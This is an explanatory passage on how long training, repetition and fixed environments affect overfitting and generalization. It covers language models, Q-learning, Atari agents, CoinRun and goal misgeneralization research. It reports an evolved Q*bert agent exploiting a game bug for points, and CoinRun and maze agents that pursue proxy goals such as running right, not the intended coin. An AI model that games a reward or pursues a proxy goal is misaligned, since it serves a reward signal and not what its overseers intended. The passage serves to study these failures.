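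Results from Lovelace and colleagues support the finding on weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting coefficient P by about 70 per cent, though it also raised the loss after a single epoch. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried another remedy, random masking borrowed from diffusion language models, and estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

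### Why ensembles overfit later

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit of ensembles by splitting each model's error into two parts. The members share one part because they train on the same data. The other part differs between members because each starts from different random choices. If s is the shared error on some input and v is the variance of the individual errors, the expected squared error of an average over M members is

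s² + v/M.

Averaging shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part alone.

Their theory concerns random-feature models, which compute fixed random functions of the input and train only the weights on them. They worked out the late stages for data without label noise and models with exactly as many weights as examples. The shared part of the error levels off, but the individual part grows like the square root of the training time t. In one case, when the target depends mostly on the strongest features, the loss at late times is approximately

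C + J/√t + H√t/M,

where C, J and H are positive constants. For a single model, endless training makes the expected loss grow without bound. For an ensemble, the loss is lowest at t = JM/H, where it exceeds C by 2√(JH/M). Four times as many members should therefore train four times as long, which halves the excess. Only more data can lower C.

The best training time grows more slowly, or stops growing, when the target depends more on weaker features. If the number of weights differs from the number of examples by a fixed ratio, the individual part no longer grows endlessly. The theory shows one way that late overfitting can arise, but it does not establish that every large model gets worse forever.

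In language models, ensembles reduced the late rise. Ensembles of four reached losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters. The best number of epochs grew only as M^0.27, where M is the number of members, or by about 45 per cent for four members. The theory also predicts a later stopping point, but in its fastest case four members would train for four times as long. Kim and colleagues likewise got the best results from large ensembles when they trained each member for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model.

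Kim and colleagues trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original corpus and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

### Test error that falls twice

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep Double Descent* that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as the number of epochs grows, which they called epoch-wise double descent. They saw the same pattern as models grew larger, with a peak where, according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the models can only just fit the training set.

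Wrong labels play a large part in the second fall in test error. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes image networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noisy labels. Only the networks large enough to fit all the labels showed the second fall. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), the effect was strong in wide networks with 10 per cent label noise and absent at every width when the noise was below 2.5 per cent. It also disappeared when the researchers reduced the images to their 100 largest components of variation, which removes fine detail.

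Although text has no wrong labels in this sense, a language model still cannot predict all of it, because the same words can continue in many ways. A second fall is therefore conceivable. Yang and colleagues saw only one fall and one rise in runs of up to about 100 epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues say that their law does not cover double descent. Ruling out a second fall would require much longer runs.

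### Memorized solutions and new problems

A model can also get better at a task while its loss rises, as a linear classifier can. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case of this in fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large corpus. They trained models on long worked solutions, usually for a fixed 51,200 updates with one solution per update, so more epochs meant fewer different solutions.

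The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. The second column shows how often the Olmo model's top prediction matched the next token of its training solutions.

| Epochs × solutions | Olmo3-7B: training tokens | Olmo3-7B: new problems | Qwen3-8B: new problems | Qwen3-4B: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
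| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 128 × 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Memorization and generalization went together for Olmo, which did more than twice as well after memorizing 400 solutions as after reading 51,200 once. Over the same range, its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, and it grew more confident in predictions that did not match them. Both Qwen models got worse at the highest epoch counts, but they also had fewer solutions to learn from, so the table can't show whether repetition caused the decline.

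Much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished 24 per cent of their answers, against about 89 per cent after 32 epochs. Taken at face value, these rates mean that about 70 per cent of the one-epoch Olmo model's finished answers were right, compared with about 44 per cent after 32 epochs. This does not show that the one-epoch model reasoned better, because the problems it finished were probably the easier ones, but accuracy alone overstates how much the repeated training improved reasoning.

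The solutions did not need to be correct. With 6,400 updates and 16 epochs, the model scored 40.0 per cent on the 2024 maths problems after training on solutions with wrong final answers, and 37.3 per cent after training on solutions with right ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mainly brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining. The results on wrong solutions and unfinished answers fit that explanation, though the researchers did not isolate the cause.

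## An agent that plays one unchanging game

In a fixed environment, unlimited training can provably produce the best possible policy if the agent stores what it learns in a table. The proof no longer applies if the agent uses a neural network instead, and extra training steps can even leave it unable to learn.

### A table that converges

Q-learning is a method that estimates a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, with each step of delay multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When action a earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent changes one entry of its table:

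Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

Here α is the step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′. The agent uses one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping.

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the entries converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and infinitely many tries of every action in every state. Each entry's step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the entry can move any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. Using α = 1/n for an entry's nth update satisfies both conditions.

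Take a corridor with two squares, A and B. Moving right leads from A to B for no reward, and from B to the exit for a reward of 1. Moving left ends the episode with nothing. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all entries starting at zero, an agent that keeps moving right from A gets these values:

| Episode | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
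| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The value of the reward at the exit spreads back through the corridor one square at a time. The corridor has no randomness, so a constant step size is enough for the values to converge. The agent stores these values in a table, so if someone adds a third square, its entries hold only their starting values, whatever the agent has learned about A and B. This doesn't matter while the corridor stays the same, because the agent never leaves the states it has stored.

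The guarantee also depends on fresh experience. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 0.4. If an agent tries the first action twice, gets 0 both times, and then replays those memories forever, it will settle on the second action, though the first is better on average. Watkins and Dayan point out that replaying old episodes endlessly gives the best policy for the observed sample, which may not be the best one for the environment.

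An Atari console has 1,024 bits of memory and so more than 10³⁰⁸ possible states, far too many to store in a table. A neural network can estimate a value for every state, but updating it for one state also changes its values for others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that the changed values can include the one the agent is using as its target.

Value estimates can diverge even in a model with one parameter, w, that estimates the value of state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, where the game ends, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update for state 1 moves w toward 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times as large. An update for state 2 multiplies w by 0.6, so equal numbers of both updates bring w to zero, but with seven updates of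 state 1 for each update of state 2, w grows forever. A table with separate entries for the two states would converge with either mix of updates.

### Replaying a perfect game

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test for reinforcement learning, runs dozens of Atari games on an emulator. In its original version every game began in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of button presses. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm that does exactly this, which they call the Brute. It works as follows:

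1. The Brute treats the entire history of actions and screens since the start of the game as the state. The histories form a tree that branches at every choice of action.
2. It plays a game, usually taking the action with the highest value found so far and occasionally a random one. Random actions become rarer at points it has visited often, so most of the search goes into improving the best game so far.
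3. After the game it works backwards from the last action to the first. Each action's value becomes the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the best known action after it. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
4. It starts again from the beginning with the updated tree.

If a random detour late in the best game earns more points, the new ending replaces the old one. One try is enough because the same actions will earn the same points next time. The Brute doesn't need to interpret what a screen shows, since it uses screens only to label positions in the tree.

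Machado and colleagues compared it with two learning agents on five games. One was DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network, and the other was a linear model that used hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent played for 50 million frames, which is more than nine days of continuous play. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training, first in the original emulator and then with a small random disturbance called sticky actions.

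| Game | Brute: original / sticky | Linear model: original / sticky | DQN: original / sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 / 308 | 4,173 / 3,411 | 3,501 / 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 / 428 | 2,098 / 1,851 | 4,687 / 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 / 81 | 1,340 / 1,204 | 1,397 / 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 / 148 | 723 / 583 | 673 / 687 |

In the original emulator, the Brute won two of the five games. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, it beat the best learning agent of the time on 45 of 55 games.

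With sticky actions, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the agent's choice with probability 0.25 at each frame. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, or about 6 milliseconds, which a human player would hardly notice. But a plan with 100 changes of action has only a 0.75¹⁰⁰ chance of running exactly on time, about 3 in 10 trillion. After a deviation, the Brute soon reaches histories for which it has no stored values, while an agent that reads the screen can respond to where its character is.

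The Brute lost between 62 and 100 per cent of its score. DQN lost at most 11 per cent and gained slightly in two games, and the linear model lost at most 19 per cent. All three trained from scratch with sticky actions, so these figures measure what each can learn in a slightly noisy game, not whether a policy learned without noise would still work once noise is added. In earlier work by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents that had memorized their games did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. Agents trained with some randomness held up better, but scored lower in the original emulator.

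The timing of the randomness also matters. Sticky actions add it throughout the game, whereas many researchers had only made their agents wait a random number of frames, often up to 30, before starting to play. The game is still deterministic after the wait, so an agent could memorize 31 sequences, one for each delay.

With unlimited time, a search that kept trying every action would find the best possible sequence. But the agents had 18 actions and up to 3,600 decisions in a five-minute game, which makes about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ sequences, and 50 million frames are enough for only about 2,800 full-length games. A real run can therefore fall far short of the best sequence. In Freeway, the Brute scored 1.1, while the learning agents scored 32.

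### When the best policy uses a bug

The best policy for a simulator exploits its mistakes. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which uses no gradients. In each round it tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network and moved the parameters toward a weighted average of the 50 best. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors.

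In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, an agent found a bug during one run. It finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. The previous record was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), and the game's original developers had not known about the bug.

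The trick was fragile. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 games that differed only in how long the agent waited at the start, it scored low in 22. This suggests that the network had learned a precisely timed routine more than a general way to exploit the bug, though nobody tested it with sticky actions. The other two Q\*bert runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so the same amount of training in the same fixed game did not reliably lead to the exploit.

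A simulator bug can also make good play look like failure. In Asterix, the emulator gave a reward of minus one million when the score reached a million. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an agent whose scores climbed to a million and then seemed to collapse, although it was playing almost perfectly. An agent that maximized the emulator's reward would have stopped scoring just short of a million.

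### Many updates on the same experience

Most agents that learn values with a network store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Developers can choose how many times to update the network for each new step in the environment. *R2R2* (2026) says that standard methods made one update per step to avoid overfitting, and that recent ones tend to use around 20. More updates let the agent learn more from each step, which matters when experience is hard to collect, as it is with real robots.

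Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case of this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), in which one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. After collecting just 100 data points, the agent made 100,000 updates on them and then went back to normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million new steps. They call this tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning the primacy bias.

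The agent's data were good enough to learn from. In another experiment, an agent made nine updates per step and failed at the same task. When the researchers gave its buffer to a new agent with random starting parameters, the new agent quickly learned to run. This suggests resetting some or all of the network's parameters from time to time while keeping the buffer. Across a set of control tasks, resetting SAC every 200,000 steps raised its typical score from 501 to 656. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. On tasks the agent could already learn well, resets caused only short dips in performance.

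Researchers describe the damage more generally as a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. This loss occurs even when the task never changes, and *AltNet* (2025) says its precise cause is unknown.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, dispute that overfitting is the cause. They repeated the experiment on an easier task, with 1,000 data points and 25,000 to 100,000 updates before normal training. More updates delayed learning but did not always prevent it. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but the critic's estimates grew far larger. They were far too high even for the states and actions in the buffer, which an overfitted critic should get right.

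They trace the error to actions the agent has never tried. The critic estimates the values of these actions without data, the actor learns to choose the ones with high estimates, and these estimates then enter the targets for the next updates. Forcing the actor to stay close to actions in the buffer greatly reduced the growth. Rescaling the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length stopped it completely, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. With this change and eight updates per step, agents did about as well as agents with resets and 32 updates.

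This explanation fits the experiment with the reused buffer just as well, since a new network starts with reasonable estimates. Newer work also supports it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran 612 training runs with large critics and 2 to 16 updates per step. On one task, more than three quarters of the critic's units had gone dormant, a common sign of lost plasticity, but the agents kept improving. The runs that failed were those whose value estimates grew fast. In a walking task with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds broke down within 80,000 steps. How fast the estimates had grown by step 15,000 helped predict which runs would fail first, but the share of dormant units did not.

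Of the 33 runs that survived, 30 still had growing estimates when they ended, so some would probably have failed with more training. Normalizing the critic's layers prevented every breakdown in a separate set of 32 runs, but their median final score was lower than that of runs without normalization.

Randomness in the environment exposes memorized play, but it can also make this failure more likely. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to what SAC agents observed in three control tasks. They measured plasticity by training copies of the critic to fit small random changes and checking how much the error fell after a fixed number of updates. On the two harder tasks, noise was associated with lower plasticity, and the relative benefit of resets grew as noise increased. On the easiest task, noise seemed to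 preserve plasticity. The worst failure occurred with a four-legged robot under heavy noise, when value estimates exploded and training never recovered.

Repeated updates on the same data can also harm language models. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), models updated two or four times on each batch of their own answers, instead of once, soon gave nearly the same answers every time and stopped improving consistently on test problems.

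### Stored experience and nothing else

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed dataset of past actions. It never tries anything itself, so it never finds out when its guess about an untried action is wrong. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the policy close to actions that appear in the data.

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, worked out when the errors grow. Late in training, when a network responds almost linearly to small updates, the critic's error changes at a rate set by

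S = γK(X′, X) − K(X, X).

K(X, X) measures how strongly an update moves the predictions it is meant to correct, and K(X′, X) measures how strongly it moves the next-state predictions that serve as targets. In the model with values w and 2w, an update for state 1 moves the target twice as much as the prediction, so S = 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08 each time, as before. In supervised learning the targets are fixed, so the first term would be missing, S would be −1, and the error would shrink by 10 per cent per update.

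For larger networks, S is a matrix, and errors shrink to zero with small enough steps if all the eigenvalues of S have negative real parts. Qiao and colleagues proved this for Adam, assuming that the network's responses and the preferred actions have stopped changing. They then tracked the condition in two offline training runs. It held in a walking task, where training stayed stable, and failed in a task with a robotic hand, where the critic's loss exploded.

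A table always meets the condition. Each update changes only one entry, so it shifts a target by at most as much as the prediction, and γ makes the feedback weaker than the correction. A network has no such limit. Endless training on the same experience may therefore never produce an optimal policy, and the estimates may instead keep growing until the agent can no longer learn. Arguments about reward that start from the convergence theorem don't cover this case.

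## An agent trained on a fixed set of game levels

An agent that always plays the same game can succeed by replaying a memorized sequence of moves. If it trains on thousands of different levels, it can learn to play new levels about as well as old ones. Even then, it may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in every training level. Experiments with a simple game called CoinRun show both effects.

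### How many levels an agent needs

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without touching monsters, lava or other obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 moves. Each level comes from its own seed.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game and trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They also trained agents on a practically unlimited supply of levels, so almost every episode used a new one. Each run lasted 256 million moves, or about 94,000 training steps at their settings. An agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, those with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and those with 16,000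 levels about 125 times.

The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network: training / new levels | Deeper network: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 98.1 / 97.3 |
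| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

With 8,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on its training levels. The small network still scored 1.7 points lower on new levels when trained on 16,000. Even the agents trained on 100 levels had done more than memorize them, since they finished two thirds of the new levels, though some levels are easy enough that a crude routine might finish them.

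All the runs were equally long, so agents with more levels practiced each one less. The table can't show whether the gap would reopen if an agent played 16,000 levels 20,000 times each. It might, because some transformers trained on finite task lists generalized for a long time before they memorized their tasks.

The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and test scores depends on the game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 24 points with 1,000 levels, and closing it took about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit. The researchers think that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills from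 some levels help with others.

The researchers also tried to narrow the gap without adding levels, using a fixed set of 500. Weight decay, covering random patches of the screen and rescaling the network's activations (batch normalization) all helped, and randomly switching off units (dropout) helped less. Combining several of these methods was only slightly better than using the best one alone. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, whether by replacing some actions with random ones or by rewarding the agent for varying its choices. Those runs were twice as long because the agents learned more slowly.

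The same group later extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In a separate experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order. Each episode began with the same first level and ended at any failure, so having more levels did not help an agent that kept failing early. The agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

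### What all the levels have in common

An agent can also learn to depend on features that a level generator never varies. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels of Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger. The agents won 57 per cent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of the five levels designed by people.

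In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million moves, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

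This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The agents could play new levels, so they had learned more than a table of their training levels, but they had not learned the intended goal, since they did not go to the coin.

More levels with the coin at the right end can't correct the mistake, because running to the end of them earns the same reward as seeking the coin. Adding them would be like adding training cases on which the competing functions already agree in the example with four binary inputs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many. Their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin.

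Langosco and colleagues found that agents sought the coin much more reliably when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and still more reliably when that share was larger. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, their agents found coins anywhere in a level.

Other games may need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

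If two features always occur together in training, the training method's implicit bias determines which one the agent follows. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. Which feature the agent follows seems to depend on the details of the game and the network.

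A proxy can also be a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game that rewarded them only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agents needed every key to get the most reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

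The constant feature can even be the length of an episode. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 moves, monsters were almost always present. In longer test episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 moves did not make this mistake. Too little training does not explain the error, because each agent had trained for at least 3 billion moves, by which time its performance had converged.

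### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A policy that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50 per cent.

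With this many levels, the difference of 3.6 points is too large to be sampling error. But the agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava and so may have survived longer, which means the difference doesn't necessarily show that it was seeking the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test by making the coin invisible. Their agents earned almost the same reward as before, so seeing the coin must have had little effect on where they went. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they may have been weakly attracted to it.

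An agent that collects 59 per cent of coins could easily be mistaken for a clumsy coin-seeker, so the rate means little without such a comparison. Accidental successes also weaken the correction an agent gets during training. Suppose that 2 per cent of levels have a randomly placed coin and that running right collects 59 per cent of those coins. Even a perfect coin-seeker would then beat an agent that always runs right in only 0.8 per cent of all levels. The result from Langosco and colleagues suggests that an advantage of about this size can be enough to change what an agent learns.

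Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent without giving it rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm used images from 50 of these levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person only had to choose the correct one. After another 100,000 moves of training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

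### Is "move right" a goal or a habit?

Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. By this definition, an agent that reliably reaches the right end of new levels has the goal of getting there. But the agent might just have a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. That habit would be more general than a table of levels, because it works on levels the agent has never seen, but it would not involve steering toward any particular place.

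To test whether an agent has the goal of reaching the right end or only a habit of moving right, one could put the player in a dead end that it can leave only by going left. An agent with the goal would turn back, while one with the habit would keep pushing right. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a similar test, which keeps the environment the same but puts the agent on a path it would not normally take. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) had already shown that agents can pick up correlations that hold only along their usual paths, and form habits that fail elsewhere.

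Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was moving right or moving to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and continued right all 114 times it got there. This rules out the wall as its target, but the result fits both a habit of pressing right and a goal of getting as far right as possible.

The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor, however, went past that point. So even if "move right" was a goal of the actor, the agent as a whole did not have a single consistent goal.

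The maze agents give better evidence of goals. Reaching the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze usually requires turning in several directions, so a habit of moving one way can't explain it. Brown and Young also trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes that changed every episode. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of them new to it. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, with 89.7 per cent accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, although training had only rewarded them for reaching one particular object at a time.

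These preferences also depended on earlier training. When Brown and Young trained agents on a second object, the agents kept some of their preference for features of the first. Two agents that finish training on the same task can therefore pursue different things in other settings.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent is goal-directed. It compares how probable the agent's path would be in two cases. In the first, the agent heads for a target square, with occasional random moves. In the second, it follows a fixed table that maps what is directly in front of it to an action. The test averages over all possible target squares in the first case and all possible tables in the second. On a 20 × 20 grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and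 moved at random everywhere else.

The researchers had scripted these paths, so the test worked on clear examples but did not settle the CoinRun case. The test also takes too much computation in complex environments. Its result depends on which tables are included, because an agent following a table that also used the agent's position could reach a fixed square just as reliably.

Looking inside the network can also help. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels in a maze agent's network that track the cheese's position. Editing these channels often sent the agent to a square the researchers chose, but moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of finding it. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited a CoinRun agent's network and verified the effects by checking which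 hazards then made it fail. This shows that the network has parts for detecting obstacles, but an agent needs those whether it runs right out of habit or to reach a goal.

### Choosing levels that separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out when training will distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short on the intended goal. For a mouse that should find cheese but may have learned to go to the corner, most distinguishing levels have the cheese outside the corner.

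Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. A mouse that goes to the corner earns nothing in those levels, so its average reward is 1 − α, while a mouse that seeks the cheese averages 1. With α = 0.001, the averages are 0.999 and 1, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with either policy. The paper's first theorem states the general result.

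Training until the average reward was exactly optimal would rule out the corner policy for any α above zero. If α is zero, the two policies are tied, and no amount of training will separate them by reward.

Instead of the average reward, one can train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. The corner policy has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones. An adversary that chooses levels with the highest regret would therefore show the mouse only distinguishing levels until it learned to seek the cheese.

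The aim, called minimax regret, is to minimize the highest regret. The paper's second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of this optimum earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels. This is because an ideal policy, which can see the whole level, has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires the reward in them to be correct.

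Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. When they sampled levels at random, agents needed about 10 per cent in two games, "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests". In the third, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. These results suggest that the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

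The regret-based methods stored and replayed levels where the agent had high regret, and one method also made edited copies of those levels. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with less. The editing method worked at every share above zero in all three games when the researchers supplied the exact best score for each level.

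In practice, the best score is usually unknown, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest reward the agent had earned in the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling in keys and chests. The agent seldom got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low and the adversary failed to select those levels. When there were no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to select unless its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

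Misgeneralization also depended on how the game presented its objects. In the dish game, the mouse's input marked the dish in six layers of the grid but the cheese in only one. When the researchers marked each object once, even random sampling was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Giving the dish more layers made misgeneralization much more likely, which fits the idea that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier to detect.

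The researchers also trained agents in the dish game for up to 1.5 billion moves instead of 200 million. With random sampling and distinguishing levels making up 0.1 per cent of the total, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish and went to the cheese instead. With smaller shares, the extra training helped less and less, and even after 1.5 billion moves the agents did not match those trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

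## A language model trained by reinforcement on one maths problem

CoinRun agents had to train on thousands of levels before they performed equally well on new ones. In 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a single maths problem, and its accuracy on hundreds of other problems doubled. But the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so the result does not show that it learned to reason from one example.

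### Rewards for a checkable answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The model receives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Nobody supplies a worked solution, so the model learns only from its own attempts.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

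A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward. The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative one less likely. If six of eight answers are right, each right one gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If seven are right, the single wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the group gives no signal at all. A model that has mastered its only training problem should therefore stop learning from it.

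Developers often add two terms to this objective: a penalty on the model for drifting far from its starting behaviour, and an entropy bonus for spreading probability over more possible next tokens, which keeps its answers varied.

### The sail problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a large amount of mathematical text. To choose a problem, they trained the model on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. The top-ranked problem was about wind pressure on a sail.

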